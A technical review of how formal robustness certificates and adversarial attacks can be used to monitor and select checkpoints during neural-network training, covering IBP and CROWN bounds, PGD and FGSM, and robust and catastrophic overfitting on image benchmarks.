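# Using formal robustness certificates to monitor neural network training

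## What certificates and attacks can say about a network

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network's answer on a particular input stays the same under any change to that input up to a stated size. Researchers mostly compute certificates to evaluate finished networks. They could also compute them during training, alongside the error curves they already watch, or use them to choose among trained networks. The established alternative is the adversarial attack, a search for a small change that alters the answer. A certificate gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest change that alters the answer, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. How useful they are to someone training a network depends on how close these bounds are to the actual size.

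### Adversarial examples, perturbation balls and margins

An image classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Changes too small for a person to notice can shift the scores enough to produce a wrong answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) study images changed in this way, called adversarial examples, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and begin by defining exactly what an attacker may do. For images, the usual choice is to allow any change within a perturbation ball, which is the set of all images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε, the perturbation radius. The ℓ∞ norm measures a change by its largest single component, as here, while the ℓ2 norm uses Euclidean length. At ε = 2/255, every colour value of an ordinary 8-bit image may change by up to two of its 255 steps.

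The ball only roughly captures which images look the same to a person. Rotating a photograph slightly can change many pixels by much more than ε, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover such changes. The ball's advantage is that it is precise. Bollig (2026) observes in *Verification of Neural Networks* that it is extremely hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, whereas the requirement that small changes not alter the classification can be written in one line.

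That line uses the margin, m(x), which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a picture of a cat scores 5.0 for "cat" and 3.8 for "dog", its closest rival, the margin is 1.2. The classifier is right when the margin is positive. It is robust at x when the margin stays positive everywhere in the ball, so the whole question comes down to the sign of one number:

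M(x) = the minimum of m(x′) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

### Two bounds on one accuracy

An attack evaluates the margin at points inside the ball, and whatever value it finds there cannot be lower than the minimum M. A verifier, the program that produces certificates, works from below: it computes a number that provably cannot exceed M. If the verifier's number is positive, the network is robust at that input. If the attack reaches a margin of zero or less, it is not. When neither happens the input remains undecided. Counting over a test set gives

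certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy

where certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust, and attack accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after the attack. True robust accuracy, the share on which no perturbation in the ball causes an error, is usually unknown. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, describe attack and verification accordingly as an over-estimate and an under-estimate of the same thing.

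*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports realistic figures for a published network retrained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The training method, MTL-IBP, rewards the network both for resisting attacks and for being easy to certify. At ε = 2/255, the network classified 80.04% of the unmodified test images correctly. The verifier CROWN proved 50.09% robust, and 68.76% were still classified correctly under attack. Out of 100 images, the network gets about 20 wrong without any attack, the attack breaks another 11, the verifier proves 50 robust, and 19 are undecided, so the true robust accuracy is between about 50% and 69%.

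Suppose the next checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved a little later in training, has 55 proved images. The guaranteed minimum has risen, but true robust accuracy may have fallen, say from 65 to 58, while the network became easier to verify. Or suppose attack accuracy drops from 69 to 60. At most 60 images are now robust, but the true number may have been 57 at both checkpoints, with the attack now finding more of the existing weaknesses. A rise in attack accuracy is even harder to interpret, since a network can become harder to attack without becoming more robust. If the later checkpoint instead had 70 proved images, it would be more robust on this test set than the earlier one, which had at most 69 robust images, regardless of any weakness in the verifier or the attack. Fewer undecided images only narrow the range of possible values for robust accuracy, and their number can shrink while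 the number of proved images and attack accuracy both fall.

Certified accuracy also requires labels, because it counts only the inputs a classifier gets right. Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest change of class whether or not the current class is correct, so a classifier that always returned the same class would receive a certificate for every input. It would score badly on a labelled test set, but the problem matters a good deal in deployment, where there are no labels.

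### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust. All the inequalities above depend on soundness, which some methods guarantee only with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. A complete verifier is sound and, given enough time, determines whether each input is robust. An incomplete verifier is sound and fast, but it may fail to certify a robust input because its lower bound on the margin is too low.

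Different verifiers can certify very different shares of test images for the same network. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MTL-IBP, tested several verifiers on its own CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255. Interval bound propagation (IBP), which pushes a lower and an upper value for each neuron through the network, certified 0.00% of the test images. The better of IBP and CROWN, which bounds the network by linear functions, certified 51.35%. A complete verifier, which keeps splitting the problem into easier pieces, certified 63.24%. All three figures are lower bounds on the same true robust accuracy. That accuracy may be higher than even 63.24%, because the complete verifier had at most 1,800 seconds per image and an image on which it ran out of time did not count as proved.

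Networks that were not trained for certification are much harder to certify. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, yields good accuracy under attack, but Li and colleagues report that most incomplete verifiers cannot certify high robustness for the resulting models. A certified curve recorded during such a run might stay near zero throughout, and the engineer could not use it to judge whether robustness was improving.

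### Why exact verification is hard

Most work on complete verification concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output max(0, z) for an incoming value z. A ReLU is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. If the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, and solving a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers handle efficiently, shows whether any input with those states produces a wrong answer. But there can be far too many combinations of states to check one by one. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which allow 2^300 combinations, about 10^90. Their solver still proved several properties because it could ignore many of the ReLUs and split the problem into a ReLU's active and inactive cases only when it had to. A small ball of inputs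 also requires less splitting, because many ReLUs keep one state throughout it.

Katz and colleagues also stated that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time and that a fast general method would yield fast methods for every other problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and closed gaps in the proofs of both claims. In the proof that solutions can be checked in polynomial time, Katz and colleagues used the offending input itself as the proposed solution, without showing that it can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a short list of which ReLUs are active and which are inactive, then solve a linear program to check whether an offending input produces that pattern.

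The hardness half translates 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. Every variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, small groups of neurons compute NOT and OR, and an output neuron counts the satisfied clauses. An input that drives the count to its maximum is then a solution of the formula, provided that the inputs are really 0 or 1 and not, say, 0.4. To enforce this, Sälzer and Lange attach to each input x the expression

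max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The corresponding part in the original construction let every value between 0 and 1 through.

Simplifying the network does not make verification much easier. Sälzer and Lange show that one layer and a single output are enough for hardness, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for deep networks only four neurons wide. The NP-complete problem is deciding whether a violating input exists. A certificate has to establish that none does, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that this complementary problem is coNP-hard even for two layers. Li and colleagues note that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time incomplete verifier can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would certify.

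None of this proves that complete verification must take exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes exponential time, suggested that it must, until two papers refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), the exponent in the new 3-SAT running time is n·log log n/√(log n) for n variables, which grows only slightly more slowly than n. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this kind gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. Complete verifiers still rely on branch and bound, the splitting procedure mentioned above, which takes exponential time in the worst case.

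### How the standard attack works

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues made standard, searches the ball for a point where the network's loss is high. The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, and it grows as the score for the correct class falls relative to the scores for the other classes.

1. Pick a random starting point x₀ in the ball around the original image.
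2. Run the network forward on the current point and compute the loss L.
3. Run a backward pass to obtain the gradient of L with respect to the pixels, leaving the weights alone.
4. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
5. Clip any pixel that has left the ball to the nearest allowed value, then return to step 2.

In symbols, with Π for the clipping and y for the correct class:

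xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

An attack of k steps takes k forward and k backward passes, plus one forward pass to read the final answer. The 40-step version that De Palma and colleagues ran before their complete verifier therefore takes 81 passes per image, while measuring ordinary accuracy takes one. Each restart from a new random point adds the same number of passes again.

Mądry and colleagues found that the loss in a PGD attack levelled off after a few steps. When they restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that PGD might miss isolated points with higher loss. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy, and later researchers broke a number of defences that had looked strong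 under earlier attacks.

### Reading a curve, picking a checkpoint, comparing configurations

Someone training a network might use these numbers to see from a learning curve whether robustness is growing, has stalled or is collapsing, to choose which checkpoint of a run to keep, or to choose between training configurations, which may be different methods or different settings of the same method. On a learning curve, the level itself is of some interest, since a certified score of 50% guarantees that the network is robust on at least 50% of the examples evaluated. For choosing a checkpoint or a configuration, only the order of the candidates matters.

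A bound can be far from the truth and still get the order right. Write t for a network's true robust accuracy and s for the slack, the amount by which certified accuracy falls short of it. For two networks A and B, the difference in certified accuracy is

(t_A − t_B) − (s_A − s_B)

so the better network comes out ahead as long as its slack does not exceed the other's by more than its real advantage. A verifier that missed exactly 12 points on every network would rank them perfectly.

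De Palma and colleagues report figures showing both outcomes for networks they trained with three losses, CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP, which blend attacks and interval bounds in slightly different ways. The complete verifier's result serves as the ground truth here.

| Dataset and radius | Training loss | CROWN/IBP (%) | Complete verifier (%) | Slack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 52.37 | 63.78 | 11.41 |
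| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 51.35 | 63.24 | 11.89 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Exp-IBP | 47.87 | 61.65 | 13.78 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 23.58 | 26.39 | 2.81 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 23.65 | 26.09 | 2.44 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Exp-IBP | 22.96 | 26.18 | 3.22 |

On CIFAR-10, the fast bound underestimates certified accuracy by more than 11 points for each of the three networks but still ranks them correctly. On TinyImageNet, a set of somewhat larger photographs in 200 classes, it is only about 3 points too low, yet it ranks MTL-IBP first when the complete verifier ranks it last. CC-IBP actually leads MTL-IBP by 0.30 points, but the bound underestimates CC-IBP by 0.37 points more than it does MTL-IBP, which reverses their order. Choosing the wrong network here would have mattered little, because repeated CC-IBP runs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 varied by about as much as that lead,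 with a standard deviation of 0.29 points.

The errors can be larger when training favours the verifier more for some candidates than for others. De Palma and colleagues varied α, the weight their losses give to the interval bounds. Accuracy certified by IBP generally rose with α, whereas accuracy certified by tighter verifiers sometimes rose and then fell. An engineer who tuned α by IBP alone could easily set it too high. The CIFAR-10 networks retrained by Kaulen and colleagues suggest the same hazard when comparing training methods. CROWN certified 53.21% for a network trained purely on interval bounds and 50.09% for the MTL-IBP network, so the pure IBP network looks better. Accuracy under attack gives the opposite ranking, with 57.50% for the pure IBP network and 68.76% for the MTL-IBP network. The pure IBP network's true robust accuracy cannot exceed that 57.50%, whereas De Palma and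 colleagues had proved 63.24% for their own copy of the MTL-IBP configuration.

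## Stopping adversarial training with attack accuracy

Engineers who train networks to resist attacks already monitor robustness. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they attack a small set of images and record how many the network still classifies correctly. At the end, they keep the checkpoint with the best score. This routine takes little compute, and a certificate computed during training would have to improve on it. Two 2020 papers by the same three researchers explain that the routine is needed because adversarial training can go wrong partway through a run, in two quite different ways.

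### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower its loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each image that the attacker is allowed to produce:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), with the maximum taken over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f_θ is the network, δ is the change made to image xᵢ, and yᵢ is the correct class. Because computing the exact maximum is impractical, an attack such as PGD finds a harmful δ for each image in a batch, and the optimiser updates the weights using the attacked images. With a ten-step attack, each update takes 22 passes per image instead of two, so training requires about eleven times as much computation as usual.

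### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues for 200 epochs. They trained a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with many channels per layer, against a 10-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Attack accuracy on the test set peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut. It then fell, averaging 48.6% over the last five epochs, while attack accuracy on the training images kept rising. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting.

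Error on unmodified test images fell from 13.9% at the most robust checkpoint to 13.4% at the end of training, so ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the loss of robustness. Attack accuracy on the training images would have been just as misleading, since it was still improving.

The same pattern appeared on every dataset they tried. With a smaller network, a pre-activation ResNet18, robust error rose from 39.0% to 45.6% on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, and from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, they continued training a published ResNet50 at ε = 4/255, and its robust error rose from a best of 62.7% to an average of 85.5%, though these curves were noisy. Smoother learning-rate schedules gave smoother curves, but the error still rose and the best checkpoint was worse. The overfitting is weaker at small radii such as 2/255, according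 to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025). Verification is also easiest at small radii, so certificates would work best where there is the least overfitting to detect.

Robust overfitting had distorted comparisons between training methods, because the choice of checkpoint affected robust error more than the choice of method did. TRADES, a method that balances ordinary accuracy against robustness, had a published robust error of 43.4%, which many saw as a substantial improvement on PGD training. Rice and colleagues found that this figure depended on using an early checkpoint. In their own TRADES run, robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end of training. With the same architecture and the same 20-step attack, plain PGD training stopped early reached 42.3%.

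### Choosing a checkpoint on held-out images

Selecting a checkpoint by its test result leaks information about the test set. Rice and colleagues therefore set aside 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images and used robust error on them to choose a ResNet18 checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint had a robust error of 46.9% on the test set, against 46.7% for the best checkpoint picked using the test set. When training ran to the end, none of the standard remedies for overfitting that they tried, such as penalising large weights or masking parts of the images, did better on its own than early stopping.

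Every checkpoint is tested on the same 1,000 images, so much of the sampling error is common to all of them and cancels out when they are compared. This helps explain how the result can be this close even though an error rate near 47% measured on that many images has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

The check also adds only about 2% to the compute used for training. A 10-step attack on the held-out set takes 21,000 passes, while an epoch of adversarial training on the other 49,000 images takes nearly 1.1 million.

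### Catastrophic overfitting

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes adversarial training much cheaper by replacing the multi-step attack with a single step of full size:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(f_θ(x), y))

Researchers had long regarded FGSM training as ineffective. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter showed that it can work if the attack starts from a random point in the ball and takes a step of 1.25ε. With faster learning-rate schedules and lower-precision arithmetic, they trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% attack accuracy under PGD in six minutes. Mądry and colleagues' original PGD training code took about three and a half days on the same hardware.

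When Wong and colleagues started the attack from the unmodified image instead, accuracy under PGD fell to 0% over a couple of epochs, even on the training data, while the network continued to resist FGSM. They named this catastrophic overfitting. They suggest that it happens because FGSM from the unmodified image changes each pixel by exactly ε, −ε or zero, so the network learns to resist only those changes and not the ones in between.

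To catch sudden losses of robustness, "Fast is better than free" ran a 5-step PGD attack on a single minibatch of training images at the end of each epoch and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. This check takes less than 1% of the computation of an FGSM epoch. Without it, the run that started from unmodified images ended with 85.18% ordinary accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under a strong PGD attack. With it, the run had lower ordinary accuracy, 71.14%, but reached 38.86% under PGD. Stopping early did not make up for the flawed training, since the version with a random start and the right step size reached 46.06% under PGD.

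A failure like this can be detected without a proof. Running the network once on an altered image confirms whether the attack succeeded, so if PGD breaks all 128 images in a minibatch, true robust accuracy on that minibatch is exactly 0%. A verifier would certify none of those images, but verifiers often certify no images for robust networks either. Sampling error is also too small to matter much, since at 45% accuracy the standard error on 128 images is about 4.4 points, a tenth of the drop. Robust overfitting is harder to detect because it lowered robust accuracy by only eight points over many epochs, and only on images outside the training set.

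A proof is more useful for showing that a network that has not collapsed is really robust, not just good at resisting PGD. Wong and colleagues applied a complete verifier to two small networks trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. At ε = 0.1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the FGSM-trained network had 97.53% attack accuracy and 96.8% certified accuracy. The PGD-trained network had 97.66% and 96.7%. This confirmed that FGSM training, which takes less compute, had produced real robustness at that radius. But at ε = 0.3, the radius used in training, and on larger datasets, the verification problems were too big to solve in reasonable time.

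Attack-based monitoring requires a sufficiently strong attack. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked FGSM runs in much finer detail. Accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, with the collapse itself taking about 75 batches, but accuracy under a 3-step attack rose to 86% after the collapse. Pan also found an earlier warning sign in the angle between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack. Its cosine, which is 1 when the two directions coincide, fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed. Images with the smallest margins tended to lose their robustness first.

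### Preventing the collapse with interval bounds

Later researchers proposed many other remedies, including stronger random noise and step sizes that adapt during training, and they were still working on the problem in 2026 (*SORA*). N-FGSM, a popular version with stronger noise, can still collapse at large radii. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) noticed that networks trained with more attack steps also had tighter interval bounds. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, they asked whether losses designed for certified training, which tighten these bounds directly, could prevent such collapses.

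They tried three ways of combining a single-step attack with interval bounds. With α as the weight on the bounds, the first two are

MTL-IBP: (1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_IBP

Exp-IBP: L_attack^(1−α) · L_IBP^α

where L_attack is the loss on the attacked image and L_IBP is the loss computed from the interval bounds. The third, ForwAbs, adds a penalty on a rough overestimate of how wide the output intervals are, which takes only one extra forward pass.

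All three prevented catastrophic overfitting when added to plain FGSM on CIFAR-10. Without them, a ResNet18 collapsed about halfway through a 30-epoch run at ε = 8/255, and by the third epoch at ε = 24/255. The experiment shows only that prevention is possible, because De Palma and colleagues searched for suitable weights on the test set and plotted successful runs.

They then tuned the methods on validation data and added them to N-FGSM. At 24/255 on CIFAR-10, Exp-IBP reached 13.67% accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger suite of attacks, and ForwAbs reached 12.92%. Training with 5-step PGD gave 12.39% and took longer, while 10-step PGD gave 15.83%. The gains came with lower ordinary accuracy and did not transfer well to other datasets. On CIFAR-100, the new losses prevented the collapse but lowered average robustness at smaller radii. On SVHN at 12/255, MTL-IBP caused a collapse that N-FGSM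 alone had avoided.

De Palma and colleagues also compared prevention with early stopping based on accuracy under 50-step PGD, measured on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch. On CIFAR-10 at 20/255, choosing the best N-FGSM checkpoint raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 10.34% to 12.80%, while Exp-IBP reached 15.88% at the end of training without checkpoint selection. On CIFAR-100 at 24/255, the selected N-FGSM checkpoints averaged 4.34%, slightly above the final Exp-IBP and ForwAbs networks at 3.74% and 4.14%. The averages favour prevention on CIFAR-10 but not on the harder CIFAR-100, and with five runs each, the 95% intervals overlap in both comparisons.

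### Interval bounds beside attack accuracy

In a separate experiment at ε = 8/255, De Palma and colleagues tuned the losses to make a ResNet18 as certifiable as possible, and plotted IBP certified accuracy and accuracy under 7-step PGD for the same runs. Certified accuracy reached almost 20% with Exp-IBP but remained negligible with MTL-IBP. Tightening the bounds could greatly reduce accuracy under PGD compared with N-FGSM alone.

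The IBP loss can still be informative when certified accuracy is stuck at zero, because it measures how far the bounds are from proving robustness. The figures below are five-run averages for seven-layer networks that De Palma and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs.

| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 (%) | IBP certified at 8/255 (%) | IBP loss at 8/255 | AutoAttack accuracy at 24/255 (%) | IBP certified at 24/255 (%) | IBP loss at 24/255 |
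|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76 | 0.00 | 1,910,000 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 3,310,000 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32 | 0.00 | 1,720,000 | 11.47 | 0.00 | 213,000 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14 | 0.00 | 979,000 | 15.14 | 0.00 | 26,000 |
| ForwAbs | 37.92 | 0.00 | 20,500 | 14.39 | 0.46 | 8.73 |
| IBP alone | 29.43 | 29.02 | 1.92 | 16.73 | 16.56 | 2.22 |

At 24/255, N-FGSM had collapsed and 10-step PGD had not, yet IBP certified 0.00% for both. The IBP loss does distinguish them, as it is more than 100 times larger for N-FGSM. It is much less reliable for comparing different kinds of training. The rank correlation between low IBP loss and high accuracy under attack (1 if both put the methods in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed) is 0.9 across the five methods at 24/255 but −0.2 at 8/255. At 8/255, training on IBP alone gives by far the lowest loss and also the lowest accuracy under attack.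 These results come from finished networks, so they don't show whether the IBP loss would rise early enough in a failing run to be a useful warning.

For the networks trained on IBP alone, certified accuracy is within half a percentage point of accuracy under attack at both radii, so a certified curve would show their robust accuracy almost exactly. But these networks are poor classifiers. At 24/255 they classified only 23.51% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 39.99% for 10-step PGD training.

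In federated learning, many participants contribute updates to a shared model. *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (2021) used a certified loss to detect whether a malicious participant had compromised that model. The defender monitored the average loss rather than the share of points certified, because no test points could be certified for a PGD-trained model. An attacker could keep this loss looking normal on small sets of points, but had found no way to do so on 500 points after 72 hours of computation.

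### Current practice

Per-epoch PGD validation is still the norm. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast training methods and kept the checkpoint of each with the highest 10-step PGD accuracy on 1,000 held-out images, or 2,000 for the larger Tiny-ImageNet. Pan also uses this accuracy to repair runs during training, resetting the weights to a running average of their recent values when it falls too far below its previous best. On CIFAR-10, this rule reduced the share of runs that collapsed from half to zero.

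Some papers depart from this routine. *ExGrad* (2026) selects checkpoints by PGD accuracy on the test set. Rice and colleagues had warned that this leaks test data into the selection, although in their own experiment the leak made a difference of only 0.2 points. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports both the last checkpoint and the one chosen on held-out data, so readers can see any robust overfitting. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) stops adversarial training based on ordinary validation accuracy. This is risky because ordinary accuracy kept improving in Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run while robustness declined.

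Selecting networks by attack accuracy can also fail badly. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) used 20-step PGD on 1,024 images for early stopping, then compared the networks under stronger attacks. One network had 49.26% accuracy under an improved version of PGD but only 0.13% under AutoAttack. Another had 33.52% and 33.24% respectively. Choosing by accuracy under the improved PGD would have favoured the first network, which has almost no robustness. A sound verifier could not have certified more than 0.13% of the test images for the first network, but a fast one might well have certified none for either network.

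No published study appears to have used a certificate to choose between checkpoints of an adversarially trained network. The closest evidence comes from *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2021), which compared early-stopped CIFAR-10 networks with ones trained until they overfitted. The overfitted networks also had worse certified robustness, most clearly at larger ℓ2 radii. A certificate can therefore detect the damage from robust overfitting, but the study did not test whether a certificate could identify the right epoch to stop training.

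## Recording certified bounds at every epoch

A certified curve is practical only if the verifier is fast enough to run after every epoch. IBP is, because it takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes per image. However, its bounds are far too loose on most networks, and the schedules used in certified training can distort the curve.

### Interval bounds layer by layer

At the input, the lower and upper values that IBP propagates are the pixel's value minus ε and plus ε. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, describe each interval by its midpoint μ and half-width r. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns them into

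μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

where |W| is the weight matrix with all minus signs removed. The midpoint passes through the layer like an ordinary input. The half-width needs |W| because any input to the layer may move up or down, and in the worst case all the resulting changes add up. The layer's outputs therefore lie between μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so applying the ReLU to both ends of an interval gives the new interval. Alternating these two steps carries the bounds to the last hidden layer.

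Gowal and colleagues then treat the margin over each rival class as a single linear function of the last hidden layer, instead of computing separate intervals for the two scores and subtracting them. If a hidden neuron adds the same amount to both scores, its effect cancels out in the margin, whereas separate intervals would count it twice.

A small network shows the whole calculation. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 0.5, and two hidden units:

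h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

The margin is h₂ − h₁, which is 0.5 for the unmodified input. At ε = 0.1, IBP proceeds as follows.

1. Each input lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. So x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7.
3. After the ReLUs, h₁ lies between 0 and 0.2, and h₂ between 0.3 and 0.7.
4. The margin is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

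The lower bound is positive, so the network is robust at ε = 0.1. For any ε up to 0.25, the same steps give a lower bound of 0.5 − 4ε, so IBP proves robustness up to ε = 0.125.

The true limit is twice the IBP limit. When x₁ is at least x₂, the margin simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.5, and otherwise it is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. Both expressions have a minimum of 0.5 − 2ε, which is positive for ε below 0.25. IBP gives a smaller limit because its last step combines the minimum of h₂ with the maximum of h₁, which cannot occur together. At ε = 0.1, h₂ falls to 0.3 only when both inputs are 0.4, while h₁ rises to 0.2 only when x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.4.

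The same pass also yields a certified loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, can be written as

L = log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ))

where mⱼ is the margin over rival class j. Replacing each margin by its lower bound gives a number that the loss cannot exceed anywhere in the ball. This is the IBP loss that De Palma and colleagues reported. Once it drops below log 2, about 0.69, on a given image, every margin must be positive and the image is certified.

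IBP needs two matrix multiplications per linear layer, while an ordinary forward pass needs one. Gowal and colleagues timed training on a small MNIST network at 1.5 seconds per epoch for ordinary training, 3.5 for IBP training and 8.5 for adversarial training with seven PGD steps. Monitoring takes less compute than training because it needs no backward pass. Checking 1,000 held-out images with IBP takes the equivalent of about 2,000 forward passes, compared with 21,000 passes for a 10-step attack.

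### Tighter bounds and their cost

CROWN recovers some of the lost radius by remembering how neurons depend on the inputs. When a ReLU's input z may be negative or positive, between l and u, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

with α = 1 if u is larger than |l|, and α = 0 otherwise. In the small network, the input to h₁ lies between −2ε and 2ε, so the upper line is (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ε. The unit h₂ stays active throughout the ball, so it equals x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 and needs no approximation. Subtracting one from the other gives

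margin ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5 − ε

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are at their lowest, where it equals 0.5 − 3ε. CROWN therefore proves robustness up to ε = 1/6, or about 0.167.

| Perturbation radius ε | IBP lower bound | CROWN lower bound | True minimum margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the margin. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, then replaces each uncertain ReLU by its lower line if the weight is positive and by its upper line if the weight is negative. It repeats this for each earlier layer until only a linear function of the pixels remains. To minimise that function over the ball, it sets each pixel to its lowest or highest allowed value, depending on the sign of its coefficient.

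Most of CROWN's computation goes into finding l and u for every ReLU, because it runs the same backward procedure separately for each hidden neuron. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) proposed CROWN-IBP, which takes the hidden neurons' bounds from IBP and runs the backward procedure only for the margins. They also worked out how the amount of computation grows for a network with L layers, n neurons per layer and K classes. The last column below applies their formulas to a network with 7 layers of 1,000 neurons and 10 classes, ignoring constant factors except IBP's factor of 2.

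| Method | Order of cost per image | Cost relative to a forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Ln² | 1 |
| IBP | Ln² | about 2 |
| CROWN-IBP | Ln²K | about 10 |
| CROWN | Ln²(Ln + K) | about 7,000 |

By this count, CROWN-IBP takes about half as much computation as a 10-step PGD attack when there are ten classes, but roughly ten times as much when there are 200. A later variant called loss fusion removes this dependence on the number of classes by bounding the loss directly as a single number. An engineer could use it to plot certified loss and still count the images whose loss bound falls below log 2.

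CROWN takes more computation than IBP but does not always give tighter bounds. Zhang and colleagues trained four-layer networks with IBP, verified them with both methods, and reported the verified error, which is 100% minus certified accuracy. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, it was 10.68% with IBP and 65.26% with CROWN. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it was 73.34% with IBP and 82.68% with CROWN. CROWN can do worse because its lower line for some ReLUs has slope 1, so it falls below zero for negative inputs, where the ReLU's output and IBP's lower bound are both zero. Both methods are sound, so a monitor that runs both can keep the higher bound for each image.

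### Why the bounds start out useless

In an ordinary forward pass, random positive and negative weights largely cancel each other. Standard initialisations rely on this cancellation and make the weights just small enough to keep activations about the same size from layer to layer. IBP uses the absolute values of the weights to compute interval widths, so nothing cancels and the intervals widen at every layer.

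Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, measured this widening by the difference gain, which is the average interval width at one layer divided by the average width at the layer before. For a newly initialised network it is

difference gain = (n/2) · E|W|

where n is here the number of inputs to each neuron and E|W| is the average size of a weight. The factor of one half appears because a ReLU removes, on average, half of an interval's width. With Xavier initialisation, a common default, the gain is √n/4. That is 6 for a neuron with 576 inputs, 8.5 for one with 1,152 and 45 for one with 32,768. The seven-layer convolutional network that Shi and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 has layers of all these sizes, and between its first and last hidden layers the gains multiply to more than 100,000.

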